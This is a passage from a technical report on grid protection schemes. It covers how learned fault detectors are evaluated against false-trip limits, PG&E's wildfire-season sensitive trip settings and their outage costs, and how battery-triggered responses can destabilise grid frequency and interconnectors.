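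To keep the test honest, Oelhaf and colleagues divided the episodes into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each group had been the test. They set aside 15% of the training episodes for choosing the threshold. Repeating everything with three random seeds gave 15 runs per detector, or 60 in all. The average results were:

| Detector | ROC AUC | Missed windows, developed fault | Missed windows, start of fault | Episodes with a false trip after clearing |
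|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Neural network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
| Unequal-current rule | 0.96966 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 19.1% |

The three learned detectors have almost the same ROC AUC, but once a fault had developed, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many windows as the boosted trees. ROC AUC averages over every false-trip rate from 0 to 100%, while a limit of 0.1% uses only the first thousandth of that range. A detector can therefore be much worse within the limit and still have almost the same ROC AUC.

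Logistic regression's miss rate also depended heavily on the type of fault. It missed 4.8% of windows in faults from one phase to ground, 2.4% in faults between two phases and 0.2% in faults that connected two phases to ground. Since faults on a single phase are the most common on real grids, its average miss rate on a real line could be higher than 1.99%. All three learned detectors did worst on faults with high resistance, which draw less current. The simulated resistances stop at 10 ohms, but a tree touching a line can have a far higher resistance.

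Almost all the false trips came after the fault had cleared, while the currents and voltages were still settling. For the boosted trees, the rate well before the fault was only 0.006% of windows, less than a twentieth of the rate after clearing. A stricter limit removes most of these trips but adds misses:

| Limit per window | Boosted trees: missed windows | Boosted trees: episodes with a false trip after clearing | Neural network: missed windows | Neural network: episodes with a false trip after clearing |
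|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 11.3% | 0.008% | 12.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.195% | 1.6% | 0.039% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 1.575% | 0.2% | 3.128% | 0.3% |

The best detector depends on the limit on false operations. At a limit of 0.01%, the neural network misses a fifth as many windows as the trees, but at 0.001% it misses twice as many. Logistic regression gets worse much faster as the limit tightens, missing 46% of windows at the strictest limit.

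In 17 of the 60 runs, the false-trip rate on the held-out episodes exceeded the 0.1% limit, reaching up to 1.9 times the limit. The averages stayed below it, at 0.08% to 0.09%. Some overshoot is expected because the rule chooses the threshold that uses as much of the allowance as possible on one set of episodes, which leaves no margin for differences in the next. An engineer who has promised a rate of 0.1% should set a lower limit when choosing the threshold, perhaps 0.05%.

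The study has bigger limitations than the overshoot. Its measurements are simulated and perfectly synchronised across eight locations, and the task is detection, not forecasting. PROTECT-90 also leaves out harmless disturbances such as transformer surges, and WECC's records for 2024 include real relays that tripped on such surges because of wrong settings. Switching produces sudden jumps between samples and high-frequency energy, which are two of the features the boosted trees use. The false-trip rate in service could be much higher than 0.1%, and this study can't show by how much.

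### From a rate per decision to a rate per year

An operator who approves a scheme wants to know how many false operations to expect in a year. The answer depends on how often the classifier decides:

| Time between decisions | Decisions a year | False indications a year at 0.1% | Rate that gives one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 9 | 0.011% |
| 15 minutes | 35,040 | 35 | 0.003% |
| 1 second | 31.5 million | 31,500 | 3 in 100 million |
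| 2.5 milliseconds | 12.6 billion | 12.6 million | 8 in 100 billion |

At 400 decisions a second, a limit of 0.1% allows an average of 0.4 false indications a second. To match the western grid's record of one misoperation per element every 37 years, the limit would have to be about 2 in a trillion.

Counting each false indication separately overstates the number of false operations, because neighbouring decisions use nearly the same data. Two successive windows share 17.5 of their 20 milliseconds, and a brief spike in a sensor reading appears in eight successive windows. If the spike causes one false indication, it will probably cause several. Eight false indications from one spike would cause a single false operation, so 0.4 false indications a second might mean one burst every 20 seconds, which is still about 1.6 million bursts a year.

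In the PROTECT-90 results, false windows were much more clustered before the fault than after it cleared. The published rates imply that each episode has about 130 windows before the fault and 160 after it clears. For the boosted trees, an affected episode had about two false windows on average after clearing. Before the fault, only about one episode in 9,000 had any, but such an episode had around 80, or a fifth of a second of false indications. If these false windows had been spread at random, nearly 1% of episodes would have had one. Some unusual but steady condition may have resembled a fault.

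A limit therefore works better if it counts events. A designer can merge indications that are close together, for example less than a second apart, into one event and then limit the number of events per year. False trips after clearing are best expressed per fault. On a line with ten faults a year, a rate of 11.3% would mean about one such trip a year, and the 1.6% rate at the stricter limit would mean about one every six years.

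### Requiring several positive windows

Under a persistence rule, the system acts only after the detector has been positive in N of the last M windows. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest this as an extension but did not test it. Relay engineers use the same idea when they add a delay. WECC, for example, recommends a short delay to ride through noise on a communication channel, provided the fault still clears within the maximum safe time.

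If errors were independent, persistence would be very effective. With a false-trip rate of 0.1% per window, the chance of three false windows in a row would be one in a billion, or about 13 false operations a year at 400 decisions a second. Requiring four in a row would reduce that to about one every 80 years.

This calculation fails when windows overlap. A spike that appears in eight consecutive windows passes a three-in-a-row rule as easily as a real fault does. To reject it, the rule would have to require nine in a row, which adds 20 milliseconds to the response. Alternatively, the rule could count only windows that share no data, but waiting for three of those takes 40 milliseconds longer than waiting for one.

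How much delay the grid can tolerate depends on the response. ElectraNet's plans for its second interconnector allowed 250 milliseconds between the clearing of a fault and full battery power, so a 20-millisecond delay would use 8% of that time. The same delay is about 27% of the 75 milliseconds that protection took to clear the first California fault. For a forecaster that decides once an hour, requiring two warnings in a row shortens preparation by an hour.

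Requiring several positive windows before acting also adds misses. Suppose a detector is positive in 90% of windows during a fault, independently each time. A rule that needs three positives in three windows detects the fault 73% of the time, while one that needs three in four detects it 95% of the time, so allowing one gap recovers most of the missed faults. In PROTECT-90, logistic regression stopped indicating a fault that was still active in 11.1% of the episodes where it had tripped, compared with 0.31% for the boosted trees and 0.17% for the neural network. The longest gaps for logistic regression lasted nearly half a second, too long for any rule to bridge while still acting fast enough to be useful.

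For the boosted trees, a persistence rule would probably remove many of the false trips after clearing, because they are short. It would not remove the false trips caused by the rare long runs before a fault, because a run of 80 windows would satisfy any rule short enough to act in time. Only more training data or a separate check on the detector would prevent those trips.

### How little a clean test proves

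A detector that makes no errors in a test can still have a substantial error rate. If its true rate is r, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After a clean test, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, and no more than that. A clean run of 1,000 quiet hours leaves room for a rate of 0.3%, or 26 false warnings a year from an hourly forecaster. One error in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

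The same arithmetic gives the minimum size of a test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs at least 3,000 independent quiet trials without an error. To show that a scheme operates falsely less than once a year, an operator needs three years of records without a false operation. Showing a rate below once in 37 years would take about 110 such years. Combining records from many lines takes less time, since 36 similar lines provide three years of records in a month. But if a single storm can cause false detections on all of them, they don't count as 36 independent tests.

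Tests on grid data usually violate the assumption that trials are independent. When Oelhaf and colleagues set their strictest limit, 0.001%, each threshold rested on zero to three false windows among about 320,000. If the windows were independent, the 3/n bound with zero false windows would be 0.0009%, just inside the limit, and the bound with three would be about 0.0024%. But the windows come from only about 1,080 episodes. The overshoot at the 0.1% limit is further evidence that they are not independent. If they were, the rate on new episodes would rarely differ from the limit by more than about 15%, but the worst run was 90% above it.

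The unequal-current rule made no false trips before the faults, but the normal operation before all 9,022 faults totals only about 50 minutes. The upper bound on its false-trip rate is therefore three per 50 minutes, or more than 31,000 a year.

Misses are much easier to rule out than false alarms. The boosted trees and the neural network both tripped within 40 milliseconds of the start of all of the nearly 9,000 faults long enough to count. The 3/n bound on the miss rate is therefore about one in 3,000, or one miss every 300 years on a line with ten faults a year, if real faults resemble the simulated ones. A few thousand faults cover centuries of operation on one line, but ruling out false alarms takes months or years of recordings from real lines because quiet operation is almost continuous.

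## More sensitive trip settings on days of forecast wildfire risk

An operator can accept more unnecessary trips on some days than on others. California's three largest electric utilities do this when they expect weather in which a spark could start a wildfire. They make the protection on their distribution lines more sensitive, so it cuts the power sooner and at a lower current. The forecast thus changes an automatic response on tens of thousands of miles of line, and several years of results are public. The trip itself still follows a fixed rule, without a learned fault detector or a battery.

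Most of those results concern Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in the United States. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion in wildfire liabilities, according to Warner, Callaway and Fowlie's *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (2025). In 2021, it began a programme called Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings.

### From the forecast to the trip

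PG&E rates fire danger from R1 to R5 with its Fire Potential Index, which combines forecast weather with the dryness of the vegetation. According to *Fast Trip Settings Program*, a comparison published by California's utility regulator (CPUC, 2022), PG&E switched a line to the sensitive settings in 2022 if any one of four conditions held: a rating of R3 or higher, relative humidity below 20%, projected wind of at least 25 mph, or a moisture content below 9% in dead vegetation. PG&E checks the conditions once a day, and a line that meets any of them keeps the settings for the next 24 hours.

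The settings lower the current at which a device trips. For one type of switch, PG&E's *Application Guide Device Profile Settings* (2022) limits this current to 60% of what the weakest three-phase fault in the device's zone would draw, as long as that is far enough above the normal load. If that fault draws 500 A, the device trips at 300 A or less. The lower setting catches weaker faults but makes the device more likely to trip on a harmless surge.

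The device then waits no more than a tenth of a second before it trips. Including the time the switch takes to open, the fault lasts about nine cycles, or 150 milliseconds. That figure comes from Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The firm monitors PG&E for the CPUC but relies largely on data that PG&E supplies.

PG&E is now testing faster trips for the most dangerous days. On days rated R4 or higher from 2022 to 2025, it found about 4.5 times as many fires, presumably per outage, with trip delays above 60 milliseconds as with shorter delays. This is based on only 20 fires, 11 of them with the longer delays, so the true ratio could be quite different. In a 2026 pilot covering 930 miles of line, PG&E removes the delay on such days, which shortens a fault from nine cycles to four. At a steady current, the energy released is proportional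 to the fault's duration, so it falls by about 55%.

### Why the power takes longer to return

Under ordinary settings, many faults clear themselves. If a branch brushes a line and falls off, for example, a switch called a recloser opens and closes again, and customers may notice only a flicker. Closing the switch while the branch is still touching the line would make a second spark, so PG&E turns off automatic reclosing when it uses the sensitive settings.

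The outage also affects more customers. Normally, the fuse nearest the fault melts and disconnects a few houses. With the sensitive settings, a device further up the line can trip before the fuse melts, and everyone beyond that device loses power.

A crew then has to inspect the line before switching it back on. This takes time in steep or remote country, and crews can miss the fault. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed PG&E's investigations of 39 fires from March to September 2025. In five, the suspected cause was PG&E re-energising a line that still had a fault from contact with vegetation. PG&E aims to have someone respond within 60 minutes, but its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) makes clear that this is not a target for restoring power.

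### Shutoffs that people order

In extreme conditions, PG&E can also turn lines off before anything touches them, which it calls a public safety power shutoff. Its staff decide when to order one. In January 2025, for example, its meteorologists tracked a forecast of Santa Ana winds. PG&E decided about a day ahead which areas to shut off, notified customers there and prepared centres where they could get help (PG&E, 2025).

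An unnecessary shutoff leaves every customer on the line without power for hours, while an unnecessary switch to sensitive settings affects them only if something then trips the line. PG&E can therefore use the settings on many more days than it shuts off power, and with a much less certain forecast. It carried out only four shutoffs in 2025 and 31 in seven years, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026).

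Shutoffs are also easier to check afterwards. Crews inspecting the lines found 1,442 cases of damage or hazards that could have started a fire, an average of about 47 per shutoff. These findings show that the wind was damaging lines, though not every case would necessarily have started a fire.

### Outages and fires by year

The 2021 pilot covered 11,500 miles of line, about half of PG&E's lines in the high fire-threat districts, the areas the CPUC has mapped as having elevated or extreme fire risk. PG&E extended the settings to 25,500 miles in 2022. By 2026, they covered 46,000 miles of line, including some in areas next to the districts, and about 2 million customers.

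In 2021, the settings led to about 600 outages affecting 650,000 customers, according to RCRC (2022), an association of rural counties. In the first eight months of 2022, there were 1,413 outages affecting 1.27 million customers, an average of about 900 customers per outage. Filsinger Energy Partners describes the yearly number of outages as relatively stable from 2022 to 2025.

The average outage in 2025 lasted 137 minutes. Over the past few years, PG&E has cut the average duration by 29% and the number of customers per outage by 15%. If those cuts are measured from 2022, the average outage that year lasted about 193 minutes, and customers lost roughly 4 million hours of supply in the first eight months. The average outage in 2025 would then have affected about 760 customers.

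Filsinger Energy Partners also counts fires started by PG&E's equipment in the high fire-threat districts. The CPUC requires PG&E to report those that spread more than a metre:

| Year | Sensitive settings in the districts | Fires that spread more than a metre | Fires of 10 acres or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 147 | 8 |
| 2019 | None | 116 | 4 |
| 2020 | None | 151 | 8 |
| 2021 | About half the lines | 132 | 8 |
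| 2022 | All lines | 87 | 5 |
| 2023 | All lines | 64 | 4 |
| 2024 | All lines | 95 | 10 |
| 2025 | All lines | 58 | 1 |

The average number of fires fell 45%, from 138 a year in 2018–2020 to 76 a year in 2022–2025. But the number varies a lot from year to year. The 2024 total was only 18% below the 2019 total, when PG&E had no sensitive settings, and more fires reached 10 acres in 2024 than in any of the three years before the pilot.

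### How much of the decline came from the settings

PG&E's estimates of the reduction differ because they measure different things. The 58% figure compares all reportable fires in the districts in 2025 with the 2019–2021 average. The 65% figure counts only fires on lines with the settings in 2024 and compares them with the 2018–2020 average. The 69% figure adjusts for the number of dangerous days.

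For this adjustment, PG&E counts only fires on days rated R3 or higher and divides by circuit-mile-days, the miles of line under such a rating multiplied by the number of days. Suppose a dry year has 60 fires in 6 million circuit-mile-days and a mild year has 20 in 2 million. The rate is one per 100,000 in both, so the drop from 60 to 20 reflects only the weather. The adjustment still treats a calm R3 day like a windy R5 day, so a year with fewer extreme days could look safer than it should.

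The adjusted rate also fell steadily from 2017 to 2022, although the settings didn't exist until 2021. PG&E's other fire prevention work in those years included cutting back trees near its lines, burying lines and ordering shutoffs. In its 2026 report, PG&E attributes the recent decline mainly to the shutoffs and the sensitive settings together, so the settings alone don't account for the whole 69%.

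Warner and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tried to separate the effects. They studied fires caused by vegetation touching distribution lines, which accounted for 98% of the area burned by fires from PG&E's distribution grid between 2015 and 2023. They trained a random forest on fires from 2015 to 2019, using the weather, terrain and type of line to estimate each circuit's daily chance of starting such a fire. They used a second model to predict PG&E's fire-risk rating, so they could identify the days before 2021 when PG&E would have used the sensitive settings if they had been available.

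They then compared those days with the days on which PG&E did use the settings, adjusting for each circuit's estimated risk, shutoffs, and buried or covered lines. The settings reduced a circuit's chance of starting a vegetation fire by 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%. Extra tree-cutting reduced it by 48%, but the interval was much wider, from 3% to 73%.

The result depends on which circuits and days the comparison includes. Using all days and all circuits in the districts, Warner and colleagues found a reduction of 32%, with a confidence interval that included zero. The reduction was 58% on a smaller set of circuits with similar risks, and 82% when they kept only the high-risk days. They prefer the last figure because it compares similar days. However, the confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the risk model. PG&E also extended the settings to every circuit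 in the districts in 2022, so that year had no similar circuits without them for comparison. If crews became better at finding damaged equipment around then, for example, the estimated effect of the settings could include some of that improvement.

Other records are consistent with a real effect but don't prove one. Outages from failed poles rose from 823 in 2020 to 2,903 in 2025, while fires from failed poles fell from 80 in 2018 to six in 2025. Either faster trips or a change in how staff record pole failures could produce that pattern. Filsinger Energy Partners is still investigating.

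### Complaints and changes to the settings

In the summer of 2021, customers in the foothills had frequent outages that lasted longer than usual. In October, the CPUC's president wrote to PG&E, requiring it to report on the programme and state how long each outage lasted, its cause if known, and how many of the affected customers have medical needs or rely on electricity to stay alive.

PG&E (2021) replied that, as it understood, other Californian utilities used such settings mainly on days with an official Red Flag Warning or otherwise elevated fire risk. San Diego Gas & Electric has had sensitive settings since about 2010 and turns them on when it forecasts extreme fire weather or a shutoff, according to the CPUC's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*. PG&E returned its circuits to normal settings after rain that November and acknowledged in an email quoted by YubaNet (2021)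 that the sensitive settings had caused "more frequent, longer-duration outages". PG&E (2022) reported that adjusting its equipment and restoring power more efficiently cut the average outage by 40% during the pilot.

PG&E has since narrowed when the settings apply. Until 2025, about a third of its inland circuits kept them on for the rest of the peak season after first meeting the conditions. This avoided frequent switching but left lines on sensitive settings on low-risk days. PG&E now turns the settings on and off with the daily rating on those circuits too.

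In a 2025 pilot, crews could switch a line back on without inspecting it first if a new tool confirmed that rain had reduced the risk since the morning's rating. If the fault was still there, the line would trip again and the crew would inspect it as usual. PG&E recorded 11 successful uses. Two outages ended in under five minutes and the other nine averaged 21 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for all outages with the sensitive settings. PG&E has also installed 507 more switches since 2023 to divide lines into shorter sections, so that each trip disconnects fewer people.

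People who depend on powered medical equipment have a particular reason to object to the settings. They can charge a battery or leave before a shutoff, but a sensitive trip comes without warning, and the outage can last "hours or days", according to a CPUC fact sheet. In 2025, PG&E gave customers at risk of either kind of outage more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent home batteries. PG&E can't fully count another vulnerable group, people who get their water from electrically pumped wells, because it knows of them only if they have applied for a generator rebate.

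In July 2022, rural counties and several local electricity providers asked the CPUC to write rules for sensitive settings. The Center for Accessible Technology, which represents disabled customers, supported the request, and the three large utilities opposed it. RCRC, one of the groups that filed the request, praised the reduction in fires but objected to the repeated outages. The CPUC held a workshop in 2023 and closed the proceeding in December 2024.

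The CPUC's staff (2026) acknowledge that formal guidance on these settings is still limited, and only PG&E has to report separately on the outages they cause. The rules for shutoffs are much stricter, and Southern California Edison paid $7.9 million in January 2026 for breaking them during two shutoffs a year earlier. A decision proposed in July 2026 would require all three large utilities to publish yearly reliability reports from 2027. Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, approved PG&E's 2025 plan but required the utility to make progress on evaluating how the settings affect safety.

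### Trips that no fire follows

If a line trips and no fire follows, the trip may have prevented a fire, interrupted a fault that would have burned out harmlessly, or occurred without any fault. Only the last of these is a false alarm in the sense used so far, and the absence of a fire doesn't show which of the three happened. Counting every trip without a fire as a false alarm would also make the settings look worse as they prevented more fires.

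The causes that crews record after each trip give only a rough idea of how many trips were false alarms. The clearest false alarms are the 13.7% of outages in 2025 that PG&E's own work set off, often when crews were switching lines for planned work. Crews found no cause for another 31.9%. If those were all false alarms too, the total would be about 46%, but a bird or a branch can cause a real fault and leave no trace.

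PG&E has already explained some of these outages with better records. The number it attributed to lightning rose from ten in 2022 to 175 in 2025, partly because it had begun to match outages with lightning records. In 2025, it flew drones along nine of the circuits with the most unexplained outages and found 86 defects that needed prompt repair, nearly all in its own equipment. Some of those defects may have caused the trips. PG&E would need to inspect similar circuits with few unexplained outages to know how many defects it would have found anyway.

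For a related system, downed conductor detection, PG&E does estimate how often a trip prevents a fire. The system looks for the electrical pattern of arcing when a broken line touches the ground and draws too little current for other protection to detect. It caused 217 outages in 2025, and after inspecting the lines, PG&E judged that 45 of them (21%) had probably prevented a fire. In 2024, the figures were 55 of 360 (15%). These are PG&E's judgements of its own system, and the other outages were not necessarily false alarms, because a broken line on wet ground is a real fault that may not start a fire.

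The yearly totals give a rougher estimate for the sensitive settings. There were 62 fewer reportable fires a year in 2022–2025 than in 2018–2020, and well over 1,413 outages a year. If the settings caused the entire drop in fires, at most about one outage in 23 prevented a reportable fire.

At that rate, preventing one reportable fire would cost at least $7.5 million in outages. PG&E values the outage time that its line sensors save at about $3 per customer per minute, which puts the average 2025 outage at roughly $330,000. PG&E's simulations of 17 fires that its sensors probably prevented in 2025 put the average loss at $1 million or less. The settings would not pay for themselves by preventing fires of that size, but they could by preventing much larger ones.

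The case for sensitive settings depends on preventing rare disasters. With 2,000 outages a year, the cost would be about $660 million. Avoiding losses on the scale of PG&E's $30 billion in liabilities once every 45 years would offset that. The true cost of the settings is lower, because ordinary protection would also have cut the power for some of these faults, though usually to fewer people. But $3 a minute is an average over all customers, and it is a poor measure of the harm to someone whose ventilator stops.

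## How a triggered response can make the grid unstable

When a battery discharges, it changes the frequency, voltage and line flows that its own trigger measures, so it can switch itself on and off repeatedly. Several batteries that react to the same event can also overcorrect together. The evidence in this section comes from calculations with round numbers, simulations of batteries that follow fixed rules, and real disturbances that did not involve a learned fault classifier.

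### One false discharge

The surplus power from a false discharge speeds up the grid's rotating machines. The energy they store rises with the square of their speed, so a 1% increase in energy raises the speed, and the frequency, by about 0.5%. The frequency therefore starts to rise at the rate

f₀ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus in megawatts and E is the stored rotational energy in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). Suppose a battery discharges 350 MW by mistake on a 50 Hz grid with 70,000 MW·s. The rate is 50 × 350 / 140,000, or 0.125 Hz per second. If nothing else reacted, the frequency would pass 50.15 Hz, the top of Australia's normal band, after 1.2 seconds.

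Other generators and batteries do react. If they cut their output by 1,000 MW for every 0.1 Hz of rise, the frequency settles only 0.035 Hz above normal, so the error has little effect on a large grid. In a region cut off from its neighbours, with a tenth of the stored energy and a tenth of the responding plant, the frequency would start to rise at 1.25 Hz per second and settle 0.35 Hz too high.

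Ending the false discharge causes another disturbance, because the other plants have by then reduced their output by 350 MW. If the battery stops at once, the grid is 350 MW short and the frequency falls as fast as it rose. A false alarm that lasts a few seconds can cause a real shortfall, which may trigger other schemes.

### How a response switches itself on and off

South Australia's newest protection scheme calculates a shortfall from the power flowing into the state and how fast the frequency is changing. If the state loses 400 MW and batteries supply 400 MW, both measurements return to normal and the calculated shortfall is zero. A controller that kept adjusting the batteries to match the latest result would then turn them off, and the shortfall would return. The designer has to add the batteries' output to the calculation or keep using the first result.

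The simplest case is a battery that is either off or at full power. Suppose the 70,000 MW·s grid is 175 MW short and has a 350 MW battery. The frequency falls at 0.0625 Hz per second with the battery off, and rises at the same rate with it on because there is then a surplus of 175 MW.

The controller starts the battery when the frequency falls to 0.25 Hz below 50 Hz, and stops it when the frequency recovers to 0.15 Hz below. Using a larger drop to start than to stop is called hysteresis. Half the gap between the two thresholds, h, is 0.05 Hz. The battery's power changes half a second after the frequency crosses either threshold, and this delay is called τ.

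The frequency crosses the starting threshold and goes on falling for τ seconds, by a further sτ. It then rises, crosses the stopping threshold and overshoots by the same amount. Its greatest distance from the midpoint between the thresholds is therefore

h + sτ

The full swing is twice that. The frequency covers it once in each direction at rate s, so one cycle takes

4(h + sτ) / s

In this example, the frequency's greatest distance from 49.8 Hz is 0.05 + 0.0625 × 0.5, or about 0.081 Hz. The frequency swings between 49.72 and 49.88 Hz, and each cycle takes 5.2 seconds. The battery switches about 23 times a minute for as long as the shortfall lasts.

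Without hysteresis, the frequency would swing only 0.031 Hz each side, but the battery would switch 60 times a minute. The cycle cannot be shorter than 4τ, whatever the thresholds. Low inertia increases s, which makes the swings larger and faster. With a tenth of the stored energy, the frequency would swing 0.36 Hz each side of the midpoint in a cycle of 2.3 seconds.

This cycle happens only when the grid has a real shortfall that is smaller than the battery's power. If the grid were 500 MW short, the battery would stay on. A classifier can therefore be right about the fault and still start the cycle, because the battery's response is too large.

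A classifier's probability can behave like the frequency in this example. Discharging the battery may remove the signs of trouble, so the probability drops, the battery stops and the signs return. The discharge could also keep the probability high, so that the battery does not stop. The boosted trees that Oelhaf and colleagues trained use sudden jumps in voltage and current as signs of a fault, and a battery that switches on abruptly causes such jumps. A classifier trained only on recordings from before the battery was installed would have no examples of either effect.

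### Stop signals, latches, ramp limits and dwell times

Designers have several ways to break the cycle. This table applies each one to the same 175 MW shortfall, and assumes that no other plant responds:

| Design | Full swing | Time per cycle | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.16 Hz | 5.2 s | Full power after 0.5 s |
| Stop signal only at 50 Hz | 0.31 Hz | 10 s | Same start, later stop |
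| Ramp limit of 100 MW per second | 0.27 Hz | 12 s | Full power 3.5 s later |
| At least 10 s on | 0.63 Hz | 20 s | Same start, later stop |
| Latch | No cycle, but the frequency keeps rising | None | Same start, no automatic stop |

These measures all reduce the switching, but none supplies the missing 175 MW without creating a surplus. The swings grow because the battery stays in the wrong state for longer. On a real grid, the extra time lets other generators adjust their output, which ends the cycle.

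A *stop signal* is a separate condition for ending the response. It works best if the response can't meet it alone. In South Australia's original scheme, the battery stops when imports fall below 550 MW, but the battery and the largest block of load would together bring an import of 950 MW down only to 600 MW. The battery therefore stops only after something else has reduced the import further. This also makes a false discharge last longer, which leaves the battery less energy for the next event.

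A *latch* keeps the response on until a person or an independent system resets it. The battery starts just as fast and can't switch on and off repeatedly. But in the example, the surplus would push the frequency from its low point of 49.72 Hz past 50.15 Hz in about seven seconds, so other plants have to cut their output by then. A latched battery also discharges more energy in a false alarm. At 350 MW, it discharges 58 MWh if it waits ten minutes for a reset.

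A *ramp limit* caps how fast the battery's power can change. At 100 MW per second, a false 350 MW discharge raises the frequency by 0.22 Hz in the first 3.5 seconds, instead of 0.44 Hz. In a real loss of 350 MW, the same limit makes the frequency fall 0.22 Hz further. The limit also enlarges the swing in the on–off cycle, because the frequency reverses direction only when the battery's output passes 175 MW, which takes a further 1.75 seconds.

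A *dwell time* is the minimum time a controller must stay in one mode before it may switch again. If the designer applies it only while the battery is on, as in the table, it never delays a start. If it also applies while the battery is off, a battery that has just stopped could go ten seconds without responding to a real fault, and generators can fall out of step in about one second.

A designer can combine these methods by having the battery start at full speed, latch, and then reduce its power slowly. Lowering the power from 350 MW to zero over five minutes uses about 15 MWh, and other generators only have to pick up a little more than 1 MW each second.

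Batteries can also avoid on–off switching by responding in proportion to the frequency deviation, a method called droop control. With a droop setting of 1.7%, a battery reaches full power when the frequency is off by 1.7%, or 0.85 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. A smaller percentage means a stronger response.

Proportional control has its own limit. If the batteries supply G megawatts for each hertz of deviation after a constant delay τ, and nothing else damps the frequency, the oscillations grow when

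f₀Gτ / (2E) > π/2

On the 70,000 MW·s grid, 1,000 MW of batteries with 1.7% droop could tolerate a delay of 3.7 seconds, but 9,000 MW could tolerate only 0.4 seconds. A larger fleet needs to respond faster and more consistently because each battery reacts to a frequency that all the others are changing.

### Switching between stable modes

A grid can be stable with a controller in either of two modes and still become unstable when the controller switches between them too often. Each switch can amplify the oscillations, and the next switch may come before they have died down.

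In 1999, the control theorists João Hespanha and Stephen Morse published a condition that rules out instability caused by switching between modes. It uses a number V, defined separately for each mode, that measures how far the system is from rest. V shrinks at a rate of at least λ while the system stays in one mode. Because each mode has its own V, the value can jump at a switch, but it grows by a factor of at most μ.

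If the controller switches N times in t seconds, V is at most

μᴺ e^(−λt)

times its starting value. If the average time between switches is τₐ, then N is about t/τₐ, and the expression becomes e^((ln μ / τₐ − λ)t). This shrinks towards zero when

τₐ > ln μ / λ

Suppose V halves every 3.5 seconds in both modes, so that λ is 0.2 per second, and a switch can triple V. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, and dividing it by λ gives a minimum average gap of 5.5 seconds between switches. If the switches are 10 seconds apart, V falls by about 59% from one to the next, but if they are 2.6 seconds apart, the bound on V grows by 78% each time.

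The condition applies to the average time between switches, so it allows a short burst of quick switches if a longer pause follows. That suits a battery, which may have to respond to two real faults in quick succession. A fixed dwell time of 5.5 seconds would block the second response.

A grid that violates the condition may still be stable, because the bound assumes that every switch disturbs the system as much as possible. The theorem also assumes that both modes settle at the same point. This assumption fits a controller that switches between two droop settings, but not a battery that switches between zero and 350 MW, because the two modes have different resting points. With such a battery, even slow switching would leave some swing in the frequency.

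The values of λ and μ also depend on the state of the grid. If a line outage halves the damping, λ falls to 0.1 per second and the required average rises to 11 seconds. A designer who calculates the required average only for a healthy grid will set it too low for the conditions in which faults are most likely to trigger the scheme.

### Batteries on one side of a link

A battery that responds to frequency can react to a distant fault, because the whole grid shares nearly the same frequency. If a power station in Victoria trips, batteries in South Australia also discharge, and much of their power flows to Victoria over the Heywood interconnector. If the interconnector is already carrying a lot of power to Victoria, the extra flow can cause the two states to lose synchronism.

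ElectraNet raised this risk after its own studies, which left out the response of batteries in other states. AEMO's *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) examined it by simulating the loss of generators in Victoria while South Australia was exporting power. The figures here come from the June 2025 consultation draft. AEMO's *2025 GPSRR Final Consultation Report* (2025) lists the significant changes made for the July version, and the only one concerning the battery studies is that they were moved within the report.

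AEMO compared three cases, using each state's battery capacity in 2024: no batteries, a response from only South Australia's 695 MW, and a response from all 2,300 MW across eastern Australia. It measured stability by the largest loss of generation that could occur without the two ends of the link falling out of step.

The link could survive a significantly larger loss of power with no batteries than with batteries only in South Australia, but the frequency fell much further without any batteries. With batteries in every state, the link was more stable and the frequency fell least. Batteries in Victoria replaced some of the lost power locally, and because the frequency fell less, South Australia's batteries responded less.

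If the frequency drops by 0.3 Hz, batteries with 1.7% droop deliver about 35% of their rated power. South Australia's 695 MW of batteries would then add about 245 MW to a link that was already exporting 550 MW in AEMO's simulations. If batteries elsewhere limited the drop to 0.15 Hz, South Australia's would add about 123 MW.

The sudden rise in exports also lowers the voltage in the south-east of South Australia, which reduces the power the link can carry. Batteries can counter this by supplying reactive power, which raises the voltage. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle and delivers no net energy. In the 2027 simulations, a 250 MW battery near the link sometimes supplied more than 100 megavolt-amperes of reactive power and made the voltage significantly more stable.

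AEMO then repeated the studies with the batteries it expected in each year to 2027, when they would total 9,255 MW. In some cases, the interconnectors could survive the loss of up to 1,000 MW more generation in 2027 than in 2024. The new interconnector to New South Wales also helped, briefly carrying an extra 250 MW or more while the voltage at Heywood recovered.

Weaker droop settings did not solve the problem. AEMO modelled all future batteries with a 4% setting, which made each respond less than half as strongly. The link became slightly less stable, by 20 to 100 MW in the cases with high demand in South Australia. The frequency also fell further, and voltage oscillations died away more slowly. AEMO reports that Tesla, which makes batteries, agreed with these results and warned that a mandatory 4% setting could affect investment.

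Most of the simulated batteries had grid-following inverters. AEMO considers this a conservative assumption because grid-forming inverters would be less likely to cause instability. It concluded that the batteries planned for the next few years are spread widely enough to keep the risk low. AEMO repeated that conclusion in 2026 but singled out Queensland as more vulnerable, because the state's only alternating-current connection to the other states is still one double-circuit link.

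The conclusion depends on all the batteries responding. If those in Victoria were already discharging at full power during a shortage, South Australia's would again respond almost alone. A classifier that triggers batteries in only one state would also concentrate the response there. The triggered response could also be larger than under droop control, which would use about a third of South Australia's 695 MW for a 0.3 Hz drop. An on–off trigger would use all of it, even in response to a false alarm.

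### Schemes that interfere with each other

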